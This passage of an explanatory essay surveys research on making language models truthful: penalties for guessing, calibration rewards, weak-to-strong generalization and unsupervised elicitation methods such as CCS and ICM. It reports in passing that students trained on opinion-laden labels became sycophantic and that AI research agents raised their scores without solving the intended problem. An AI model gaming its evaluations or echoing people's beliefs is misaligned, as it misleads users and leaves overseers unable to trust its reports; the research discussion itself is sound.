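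Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance. If the developer wants an answer only when the model is more than t confident, the penalty should be:

penalty = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3. The average score for answering then depends on how likely the answer is to be right:

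| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Declining to answer scores zero at every penalty level, so a model that is 60% sure should answer when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and decline when it is 3. The penalties apply to any answer the key marks wrong, so with a higher penalty, a model also loses more points for contradicting the key where it contains a shared error.

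The Brier score rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the average score is:

average Brier score = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Lower scores are better, and the first term is zero only when q equals p. A model that states 100% confidence in an answer that has a 10% chance of being right scores 0.90 on average, while one that states 10% scores 0.09. But under this rule alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence.

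*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) closed the loophole by giving a point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier score. If a model's answer has probability p of being right and the model states that confidence accurately, it scores p² on average. That is 0.01 for a 10% guess and 0.81 for a 90% answer, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately. In the paper's experiments, ordinary outcome training made calibration worse, while this reward improved it with no loss of accuracy.

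Leading models still differ widely in how much they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

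A high rate of guessing on questions a model can't answer doesn't necessarily make the answers it gives less trustworthy. A hypothetical model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest is right 87% of the time when it answers. One that knows 40% and guesses wrongly on only 11% of the rest is right 86% of the time, because there are three times as many questions it can't answer.

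### From questions with checks to questions without

Many disputed questions, such as how minimum wages affect unemployment, have no check that a developer could use as a reward. Training on outcomes can help with them only if something learned on checkable questions carries over.

Reasoning skill carries over from mathematics to other subjects to some extent. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and found that most of those that had improved in mathematics had improved little elsewhere. They then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. Copies that learned from whether their answers were correct generally kept or extended their abilities in other subjects, while copies that imitated worked solutions often lost some of those abilities.

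Better reasoning doesn't always make a model better at judging when not to answer. On questions about public figures, OpenAI's o3 gave more correct answers than its predecessor o1 (59% against 47%) but also more false ones (33% against 16%), according to the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025). OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims. The two models differed in many ways, so we can't attribute the rise in false answers to outcome training alone.

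Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) isolated the cause better in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. Ordinary outcome training could make models decline unanswerable mathematical problems over 80% less often. When a tenth of the training problems were unanswerable, the models largely recovered the habit of declining, and they also became better at declining on factual questions outside mathematics. Damani and colleagues' gains in calibration also extended to kinds of questions not used in training.

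These results are encouraging, but they all come from tests with an answer key. The researchers kept the test subject's answers out of training and used them only for grading, so they measured transfer from one checkable subject to another. Subjects without any check could be systematically different. People learn from being proved wrong, so they probably share fewer misconceptions in subjects where that happens regularly. Suppose the popular answer is right 95% of the time on the training questions, but only 70% of the time in a subject where nobody has ever been able to check. A model that learned from the training questions how far to trust popular answers would state 95% confidence in the uncheckable subject too, and nothing in its training would correct it.

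Researchers could measure this with questions that became checkable only recently. For example, they could ask a model whose training text ends before October 2026 to estimate how likely it is that the elliptic-curve seeds came from a joke phrase. They could also ask it about several hundred other accepted beliefs, some that later evidence overturned and some that it confirmed, and see whether training on outcomes had made the model better at telling them apart.

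## Can a model learn more than a weaker teacher knows?

When no outcome can settle a question, a developer has to train the model on the judgement of people who may know less about the subject than it does. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would repeat all the teacher's mistakes, but in experiments a capable model trained on a weaker teacher's labels usually becomes more accurate than the teacher. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. Their main explanation is that the student already has much of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, so it only has to learn from the labels what the task is.

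That can be enough to beat a teacher on average. To correct a consensus, the student must also drop the mistakes that all of its possible teachers would make.

### Three training runs

Burns and colleagues, who introduced the term at OpenAI, used three training runs in each of their experiments:

1. A small pretrained model, the teacher or "weak supervisor", learns a task from correct labels. It then labels new examples and gets some of them wrong.
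2. A larger pretrained model, the student, learns the task from the teacher's labels alone.
3. A second copy of the larger model learns the task from correct labels. Its score, the ceiling, estimates how well the larger model could do with perfect supervision.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

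In an experiment on recognising photographs, the teacher was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, so its PGR was 0.42. A different student reached 60.7%, but its PGR was higher, at 0.58, because its ceiling was 63.7%. PGR measures how close a student came to its own ceiling, so a student with a higher PGR can be less accurate.

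The main experiments used relatives of GPT-4 whose pretraining took very different amounts of computing power, up to ten million times more for the largest than for the smallest. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rose |
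| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, up to 0.4 or more when the models were closer in size | PGR fell |
| Predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a rater preferred | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | PGR stayed low |

The last task is the closest to how developers use human ratings, so its low PGR is the most worrying result. The task's "correct" labels were also the raters' own choices, so a student with a PGR of 1 would have learned to predict what raters like, including any falsehoods they approve of.

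Students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some of the teachers' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on the preference task rose and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 0.05, but finding the peak required correct labels. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

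On the chess puzzles, some students beat a much weaker teacher, but training on its labels left them worse than they had been before any training on puzzles. The larger models had already seen many chess games in pretraining. Burns and colleagues got better results in chess with a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one. The chain helped only a little on the language questions and did not help with predicting raters' preferences.

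### Letting the student overrule its teacher

If the student often knows better, training could give some weight to its own opinion. Burns and colleagues did this with what they call an auxiliary confidence loss. For a yes-or-no question, ordinary training pushes the student towards the probability of "yes" that the teacher gave. The new method pushes it towards a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability of "yes" + α × student's verdict

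The student's verdict is 1 if it currently leans towards "yes" and 0 if it leans towards "no". Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 70%, the student leans towards "no", and α is 0.75, the value used for the largest students. The target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, so training pushes the student towards "no", against the teacher's label. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so that the student can start learning the task before its verdict affects the target.

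With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The student still agreed with the teacher where the teacher was right, but copied far fewer of its mistakes. When the two models were close in ability, it made little difference or did slight harm. The method also relied on knowing in advance that about half of the answers should be "yes". EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, later tested several ways to improve on ordinary training and reported possible signs of a consistent benefit only for a version of this loss.

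The loss strengthens whatever answer the student already favours, so the same setting that lets it override a teacher's errors also lets it override a teacher's correct answers. For example, if pretraining has left the student favouring a myth and the teacher gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, the target for the correct answer is only 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225.

### The misfit theorem

Nothing in the original experiments explained why a student trained to imitate would fail to imitate exactly the right things. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain assumptions the student must improve, and by how much at least. They consider numerical predictions and measure error by the average squared gap between prediction and truth. The misfit is the average squared gap between the trained student's predictions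 and the teacher's labels. The theorem is:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

The proof is geometric. Picture every possible way of making predictions as a point in space, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared gap between their predictions. The student can reach only some of these points. The theorem assumes that the truth is among them, and that the reachable set is convex, which means that any blend of two reachable points is also reachable. Training moves the student to the reachable point nearest to the teacher. The argument then runs as follows:

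1. Draw a straight line from the student to the truth. Both ends are reachable, so by convexity every point on the line is reachable.
2. No point on the line is nearer to the teacher than the student is, because the student is already at the nearest reachable point.
3. The line therefore can't set off in the teacher's direction. At the student's position, the angle between the line to the truth and the line to the teacher is at least 90 degrees.
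4. By Pythagoras' theorem, if the angle is exactly 90 degrees, the squared distance from teacher to truth equals the sum of the other two squared distances. If the angle is wider, it is larger than their sum.

So the teacher's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit, which is the theorem rearranged.

A student can lose the teacher's errors that it has no way to reproduce, as an invented example shows. Suppose a teacher estimates house prices and makes two unrelated kinds of mistake. It overvalues old houses, which adds 0.18 to its error, and it is swayed by the house number, which adds 0.12. The student predicts prices from a weighted combination of size, age and location, and has no access to house numbers. It matches the teacher most closely by copying the mistake about age and dropping the one about house numbers, which leaves it with an error of 0.18.

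If the student is also given the house numbers, it can match the teacher's labels perfectly. The misfit is then zero, so the theorem guarantees only that the student's error is at most 0.30 − 0 = 0.30. The theorem therefore no longer guarantees any improvement over the teacher, and in this case there is none. The student in the first version did better because it could not express one of the teacher's mistakes, and the house numbers give it the flexibility to copy that mistake.

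The theorem's assumptions are fairly demanding. The reachable set is convex if the developer trains only the last layer of a network, but generally isn't if training adjusts the whole network, as it did in most of Burns and colleagues' experiments. The exact theorem also assumes unlimited training data, although Charikar and colleagues prove an approximate version for limited data and for a truth that lies just outside the reachable set. The theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no questions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the result to another measure of disagreement and warns that a student trained for too long will overfit the teacher's labels.

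Charikar and colleagues ran tests on artificial data and on the properties of molecules, and found that students improved on their teachers by roughly the amount of the misfit. For one molecular property, they compared eight students with different teachers. The student with the smallest teacher's error minus misfit also had the smallest actual error. But that error was 1.07, above the exact theorem's limit of 0.90, so the theorem's assumptions held only approximately.

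When they swapped the roles and had a good model teach a poor one, the misfit matched the accuracy that the student lost. A student's disagreement with its teacher is a sign of improvement only if the student was able to represent the truth, and the misfit alone can't show whether it was.

### Correction by neighbours

A different explanation applies to questions with a fixed set of answers. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, showed how correct labels on some examples can outweigh wrong labels on similar ones. Their teacher was a simple rule that labelled a film review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label.

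This rule would label "an incredible waste of two hours" as positive. But it would correctly label many reviews that mean much the same, such as "a horrible waste of two hours". A student that represents reviews by their meaning will place the two close together. To copy the rule's mistake, it would have to give them opposite labels, and it would then probably get some of the correctly labelled reviews wrong. Calling both negative fits the rule's labels better overall. A student that only counts words can reproduce the rule, including all its mistakes, by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible".

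Lang and colleagues prove that the student corrects labels if three conditions hold. Within each category, the teacher must be right more often than wrong. The wrongly labelled examples must have enough correctly labelled neighbours. And the student must usually give neighbours the same answer. In their experiment, neighbours were paraphrases, and the student was a simple classifier that used SentenceBERT, a network that turns text into a numerical summary of its meaning. These are the error rates for the worst of five training runs:

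| Reviews | Rule's errors | Student's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, labelled by the rule | 11% | 4% |
| Positive, labelled by the rule | 33% | 35% |
| Negative, no label from the rule | No answer | 16% |
| Positive, no label from the rule | No answer | 29% |

The student corrected most of the mistakes about negative reviews but made no net improvement on those about positive ones. The theory predicted this difference because the wrongly labelled negative reviews were better connected to correctly labelled ones, scoring 0.85 on Lang and colleagues' measure of this connection, compared with 0.50 for the positive reviews. The student also did much better than guessing on reviews that the rule couldn't label.

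Neighbouring questions help the student correct scattered mistakes, but many misconceptions affect every wording of a question. If the raters believe that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, they will mislabel every paraphrase of the question. The student could correct the answer only if it placed the question near others that the raters get right, such as questions about how joints work.

Other theoretical work gives more reasons why a student might not copy its teacher exactly. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier explanations into three groups: the student has more capacity, its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or the developer stops training before the student has absorbed the teacher's mistakes. The paper adds a fourth explanation, that the student may see too few labels to reconstruct the teacher, even if the two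 models are of the same kind.

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) divides a teacher's error into variance, which would change if the teacher had learned from a different sample, and bias, which would stay the same. Variance behaves much like independent error, and bias like shared error. In the simple models the paper studies, a student can always improve on a teacher whose error is mostly variance, but it can reduce bias only under particular conditions.

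The improvement can be large under some conditions. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses a simple type of network in which the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's. Cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would then cut the student's to a hundredth. The paper also identifies conditions under which the student doesn't improve on the teacher at all.

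### Mistakes that are easy to copy

All of these explanations depend on something that stops the student from learning the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested what happens when nothing does. In one experiment, they gave simple classifiers different amounts of information about a set of science questions. The teacher had part of the information that the student had, so the student was able to reproduce its labels. They compared three sets of labels:

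- With the teacher's own labels, the student barely improved on the teacher.
- With labels that were equally inaccurate, but whose mistakes were random, the student became much more accurate than the labels.
- With the teacher's labels plus some random mistakes, the student came close to the teacher's original accuracy.

In the last case, the student removed the random mistakes and kept the systematic ones, just as a majority vote does.

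Students also learn spurious correlations, patterns that occur with a label but are unrelated to the right answer. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels that had the same number of mistakes, but in different places. In one set, all the mistakes were on the longest texts. Length is easy to detect, and students began to copy these mistakes much sooner than those of an ordinary weak teacher. When the mistakes were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

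In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every question. In that sentence, a user gave the teacher's answer as their own opinion and asked what the model thought. The student only had to agree with the user to match the labels. Average PGR on the language questions fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and with the confidence loss from about 0.8 to 0.05. The training had in effect made the student sycophantic, and it gained almost nothing from its own knowledge.

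They give two reasons why their main results may be too optimistic. The first is that human mistakes may be easier to imitate than a small model's, because pretraining trains a student to predict people but not other models. A student with human teachers may therefore be more likely to become a human simulator, a model that answers with what a person would believe.

The other reason is that the students had already read human-level answers in pretraining, which may have made their knowledge easier to draw out. The photograph experiment partly addresses this concern, because its students had learned from images without any labels and still recovered about half of the gap. This shows that labels can draw out knowledge nobody had stated to the model. But the task was to sort pictures into familiar categories, which is quite different from finding a fact that no human has discovered.

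Weak supervision also becomes less dependable when a model faces harder questions than those it was trained on. People can usually label easy questions more reliably than hard ones, so a developer might train a model on easy questions and hope that it learns to answer hard ones too. Burns and colleagues tried this in chess, using correct solutions to easy puzzles. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to about 1500, somewhat harder than those in training. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, they did no better than without this training, and sometimes slightly worse.

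### Choosing which labels to trust

If the main danger is that the student copies the teacher's mistakes, a developer could try to remove those mistakes before training. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate from the teacher's internal activity how likely each answer was to be right. They trained it on one set of questions with known answers, applied it to other sets without known answers, and kept only the labels with the highest estimates. On multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, students trained on the filtered labels did about as well as students trained on correct labels in most comparisons.

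The filter worked on new sets of questions in the same format but got worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also needs examples of known mistakes, so if the answer key contains a misconception, the filter learns to treat it as correct. The filter could still catch a shared error if the teacher's internal activity resembled its activity during ordinary mistakes, but there may be no resemblance if the teacher has learned the error as thoroughly as a fact.

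AI agents have since made much larger gains, at least on small models. In an Anthropic study from April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 propose ideas, run experiments and share their findings to improve PGR. The student had four billion parameters, the teacher had half a billion, and the task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

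The comparison favors the agents somewhat, since they could invent methods and worked for 800 hours in total. They could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. The scores came from correct labels, so the agents used those labels to choose between methods, even though no method could train on them. A developer would not have such scores for a question that nobody can answer.

Most of the agents' methods estimate how reliable each label is. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example, based on the teacher's confidence, whether the student's prediction matches the teacher's label, and whether that prediction stays the same when the prompt changes. Where the teacher seems unreliable, the method moves the label towards the student's prediction. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, applies Lang and colleagues' idea about neighbours by keeping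 the half of the examples whose labels best fit the similarities the student finds between examples. A third, with a PGR of 0.93, starts from contrast-consistent search, which looks for a signal of truth inside the model without using labels.

The methods transferred unevenly. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried two of them on checking solutions to mathematical and programming problems. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. This second method relied heavily on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code. They also adapted the method with the PGR of 0.78 to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The gain was half a percentage point, which was within the noise.

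They attribute this last result to the starting model, whose preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels, and they suspect that a better way of eliciting those preferences would help. The agents also raised their scores in ways that didn't solve the intended problem, so the results on new tasks are better evidence about the methods than the figure of 0.97.

### New knowledge, or knowledge the student already had?

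PGR can include gains that came from pretraining rather than from the teacher's labels. In one of Uzunoğlu and colleagues' comparisons on general knowledge, the teacher answered 52.6% of the questions correctly, and the student answered 79.4% before any training on the task. Training on correct labels raised the student's accuracy to 87.0%. Before that training, the student had already covered 26.8 of the 34.4 points between the teacher's score and 87.0%, which is a PGR of 0.78. Training on the teacher's unfiltered labels raised the student's accuracy to 86.0%, and training on filtered labels raised it to 87.1%.

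Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring progress from the untrained student's score. Their results still suggest that the content of the labels often matters less than one might expect. In competition mathematics, a teacher that solved only 4% of the test problems helped a student go from 19% to 26% without any filtering, and correct labels would have taken it to 27%. The training probably got the student to use abilities it already had, since a teacher that weak can hardly have taught it much mathematics.

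Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tried to measure how much comes from each source. They trained 12 pairs of small open models on 15 language tasks, using the confidence loss. These are the average scores:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
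| Ceiling (student trained on correct labels) | 86.3% |
| Questions that the teacher or the ceiling model got right | 89.2% |

The trained student was right on 71.9% of the questions that the teacher got wrong and the ceiling model got right. The teacher couldn't have supplied those answers, so they must have come from the student's own knowledge. On questions that the teacher got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge the teacher passed on. That probably explains part of the result, but two training runs of the same model also differ by chance, so the student would have got some of these questions right anyway.

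Students gained more on tasks where they and their teachers tended to make different mistakes. The correlation between the similarity of their mistakes and the student's gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Goel and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish a cause. They also found, across 130 models, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If students gain more because models with different mistakes have more to learn from each other, future gains may be smaller.

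A student can also combine what it learns from the teacher with what it learned in pretraining. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies a mathematical model in which a task has an easy part that is specific to it and a hard part that it shares with many other tasks. The teacher can learn only the easy part. The student learns that part from the teacher, keeps the hard part from pretraining, and ends up with a solution that neither had alone. In a simpler setting, the student can beat the teacher only by smoothing out errors that come from the teacher fitting noise in its own training data. If the teacher's training has already smoothed its answers enough, the student can't beat it.

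Burns and colleagues found some evidence that training on flawed labels can make a student's knowledge easier to extract, even where the student doesn't use that knowledge in its answers. They trained simple classifiers to read the correct answers from the student's internal activity. The classifiers were right 72% of the time on the original student and 78% after it had trained on the weak teacher's labels, compared with 82% for a student trained in full on correct labels. But the classifiers needed correct labels, so this shows that the knowledge was there, but not how to extract it when nobody knows the answers.

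On this evidence, weak-to-strong training mostly draws out knowledge and abilities the student already had. The teacher defines the task and perhaps supplies some facts. A student can learn to give answers its teacher doesn't know if they were in its pretraining data or it can work them out.

### What happens to shared human errors

A student can have a high PGR and still keep every shared error. Suppose the teacher is one member of the invented crowd of 101, with 750 correct answers, 200 individual mistakes and the 50 shared ones. A student that dropped all 200 individual mistakes but kept all 50 shared ones would score 950. If a model trained on correct labels scored 1,000, the student's PGR would be 200/250, or 0.8. That equals the best median result in Burns and colleagues' experiments, even though the student would not have corrected the crowd on any question.

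In Goel and colleagues' experiment, the teacher and the ceiling model were both wrong on nearly 11% of the questions. The teacher couldn't supply the right answers to those questions, and the student got them wrong even when it was trained on correct labels.

Shared human errors are also the easiest for a student to copy. It has read them many times, so its predictions may match the wrong labels almost exactly, and paraphrases of the same question will have the same wrong label. The outlook is better when laypeople share a mistake that specialists have corrected in writing. Suppose that raters are right about thousands of medical questions and wrong about a few, including the one on knuckle-cracking. Answers based on medical texts would match most of their labels, though slightly fewer than answers based on lay beliefs. A student might learn the medical answers early in training, then drift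 towards the lay ones as it learns to match the remaining labels. That would fit the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw on the preference task.

When specialists share the mistake, the student can correct it only if it has learned something they missed, perhaps by combining facts or training on outcomes. It must also apply that knowledge to the question, even though every label it has seen on the subject conflicts with it.

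Burns and colleagues suggest having third graders supervise a strong model, which would test part of this. Children share real human misconceptions, and adults know the correct answers. Researchers could calculate PGR separately for questions that individual children get wrong and for questions that most of them get wrong in the same way. If PGR were high for the individual mistakes and near zero for the common ones, the model would be doing little more than adopting the children's majority answer.

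## Can a model's own consistency show which answers are true?

Training on a weaker teacher's labels tends to pass on the mistakes that most teachers share, so some researchers have tried to do without labels. They start from the fact that true statements are consistent with each other. If Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, then Philadelphia isn't, and a map of state capitals should mark Harrisburg. A false answer should contradict something true, so a search for the most consistent set of answers might find the true ones.

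This approach is a form of unsupervised elicitation, which means it draws out knowledge that a model already has without using labels from outside the model. It relies on consistency between answers to different questions. This is much more useful than consistency between repeated answers to the same question, because a model can give the same wrong answer many times.

### Contrast-consistent search

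The best-known early method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It ignores the model's answers and reads its activations instead, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes a text. It works as follows:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No".
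2. Run both statements through the model and record the activations at the last word.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for the "No" statements. Without this normalisation, the most obvious difference within a pair would be its last word.
4. Train a probe to turn a weighted sum of the activations into a probability that the statement is true.

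Training chooses the weights that give the lowest average loss:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term rewards consistency, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one. The second rewards confidence, because one of the two statements must be false. The formula does not use the correct answer.

Take the question of whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. These are the losses for different pairs of probabilities:

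| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

In the first row, the final probability of "Yes" is the average of 0.2 and 1 − 0.9, or 0.15, so the probe correctly answers "No". The confidence term is necessary because a probe that always gave 50%, as in the second row, would be perfectly consistent. In the last row, the probe's answer matches the myth, and the loss is exactly the same as in the first row.

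A probe that separates true from false can therefore have the two reversed. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by using whichever assignment of true and false gave the higher accuracy. They also described how compound statements could, in principle, determine which is which without labels.

The researchers tested CCS with six models on ten sets of questions, from film reviews to common sense. Their averages leave out one model that had already trained on most of the sets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one of the two answers. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. The largest gain was for T5, from 58.8% when asked directly to 71.5% with CCS, so its activations contained a good deal of information that its answers did not reflect.

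In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to encourage more wrong answers. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS stayed accurate on the same model, going from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered examples had much the same effect as wrongly answered ones, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have fallen because the unusual prompt disrupted its output, rather than because it was imitating the wrong answers.

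Transfer between tasks is better evidence that CCS had found something related to truth. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the question sets, slightly better than probes trained on each set separately. But a simpler method that doesn't use the consistency term did nearly as well as CCS, scoring 70.1%. It takes the difference between the activations of the two statements in each pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most (the first principal component). Truth may just have been the most prominent difference left in these questions after normalisation.

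### Alice's opinion

If CCS finds whatever is most prominent, it should fail when something other than truth stands out more. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, using a proof and experiments.

The proof starts with any rule that assigns "yes" or "no" to questions, such as "yes" if the question has an even number of letters. A probe can follow this rule by giving probability 1 to the "Yes" or "No" statement that matches the rule's answer and 0 to the other. The two probabilities always add up to one, and the smaller is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. No probe can have a lower loss, even one that tracks the truth. A second theorem extends the result to imperfect probes. For any probe and any set of yes-or-no answers, there is another probe that has the same loss and gives those answers.

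Training won't necessarily find such a rule. A probe can use only what the model represents, and a model may not represent the number of letters in a question. We need experiments to find out which feature CCS picks up in practice.

Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods on film reviews, using Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They first ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. All three methods classified the reviews no better than chance, and many of the CCS probes told "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. A more realistic prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. A probe trained on correct labels still worked well, so the model's activations did contain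 the information needed to classify the reviews.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the last word of the statement, rather than Alice's opinion. Another of their experiments is harder to explain that way. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice always answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. She gave no opinion on the text being classified. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, gave the wrong answer she would have given, though they did well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the correct answer.

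Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem. To predict text on the internet, it helps a model to represent what various political groups, cultures and superstitious people believe. These sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so requiring more kinds of consistency might not rule them out. A method that settled on one of them would behave like a human simulator. One reply is that a model probably contains only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and work out which is the model's own view, but Farquhar and colleagues think there would be far too many.

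### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which adds a stronger requirement that each label be predictable from all the others. Suppose a prompt lists solutions to mathematical problems, with the sound ones labelled "True" and the faulty ones "False". A model that can recognise sound solutions can work out what the labels mean and predict the next one, but it can't do this if the labels are random.

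ICM gives each complete set of labels a score:

score = α × (sum of ln P(each label, given all the others)) − number of contradictions

The first part is called mutual predictability, and α sets its weight. Suppose the model can predict each of four claims' labels from the other three with 90% confidence. The sum of the log probabilities is 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42. If one label is flipped, the model might give that label only a 10% chance. The pattern across the examples would also be less clear, which might lower the other three labels to 70%. The sum would then be much worse, at ln 0.1 + 3 × ln 0.7 = −3.37.

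A contradiction is a simple conflict between labels, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled "True", or A labelled better than B and B better than A. Counting contradictions helps to exclude trivial solutions such as labelling every claim "True", which would make each label easy to predict but would produce many contradictions.

Scoring every possible set of labels is impossible, since 2,560 claims can be labelled in 2²⁵⁶⁰ ways. ICM searches step by step instead:

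1. Label a few claims at random, typically eight.
2. Pick a claim and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
3. Resolve any contradictions this creates, choosing the labels that score highest.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a temperature that drops as the search goes on.

The search accepts some losses early, which helps it avoid getting stuck with a mediocre set of labels. It can also return to a claim and relabel it. Even when all eight starting labels were wrong, final accuracy fell only moderately. Once the labels are finished, the developer trains the model on them.

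### How well the labels work

Wen and colleagues compared ICM with ordinary labels on four tasks, using Llama 3.1 models:

| Task | ICM | Labels from outside the model | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers' labels) | 53.0% |
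| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | Not tested |

The researchers thought the results looked too good to be true, so they repeated the experiment with files without labels. One of them also replicated it independently with different code and a different model.

The Alpaca result is weaker evidence than it seems that ICM can correct people's mistakes. Each training label came from one crowd worker, and the "correct" answers in the test were the majority view of four raters. ICM therefore taught the model what raters prefer as a group better than individual raters' labels did. If all four raters made the same mistake, a model that agreed with them was scored as correct.

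TruthfulQA is more relevant, because its questions target popular misconceptions. The 70-billion-parameter model was right only about 60% of the time when asked directly. The labels it found most coherent mostly matched the documented answers, so consistency favoured the better-informed minority over the popular myth. Another possible explanation for the match is that the models had seen the answers in their training text. Wen and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, partly because the models did so poorly at first and partly because the researchers had changed the questions' format. But a model might fail to use memorised answers until labelled examples made the task clear.

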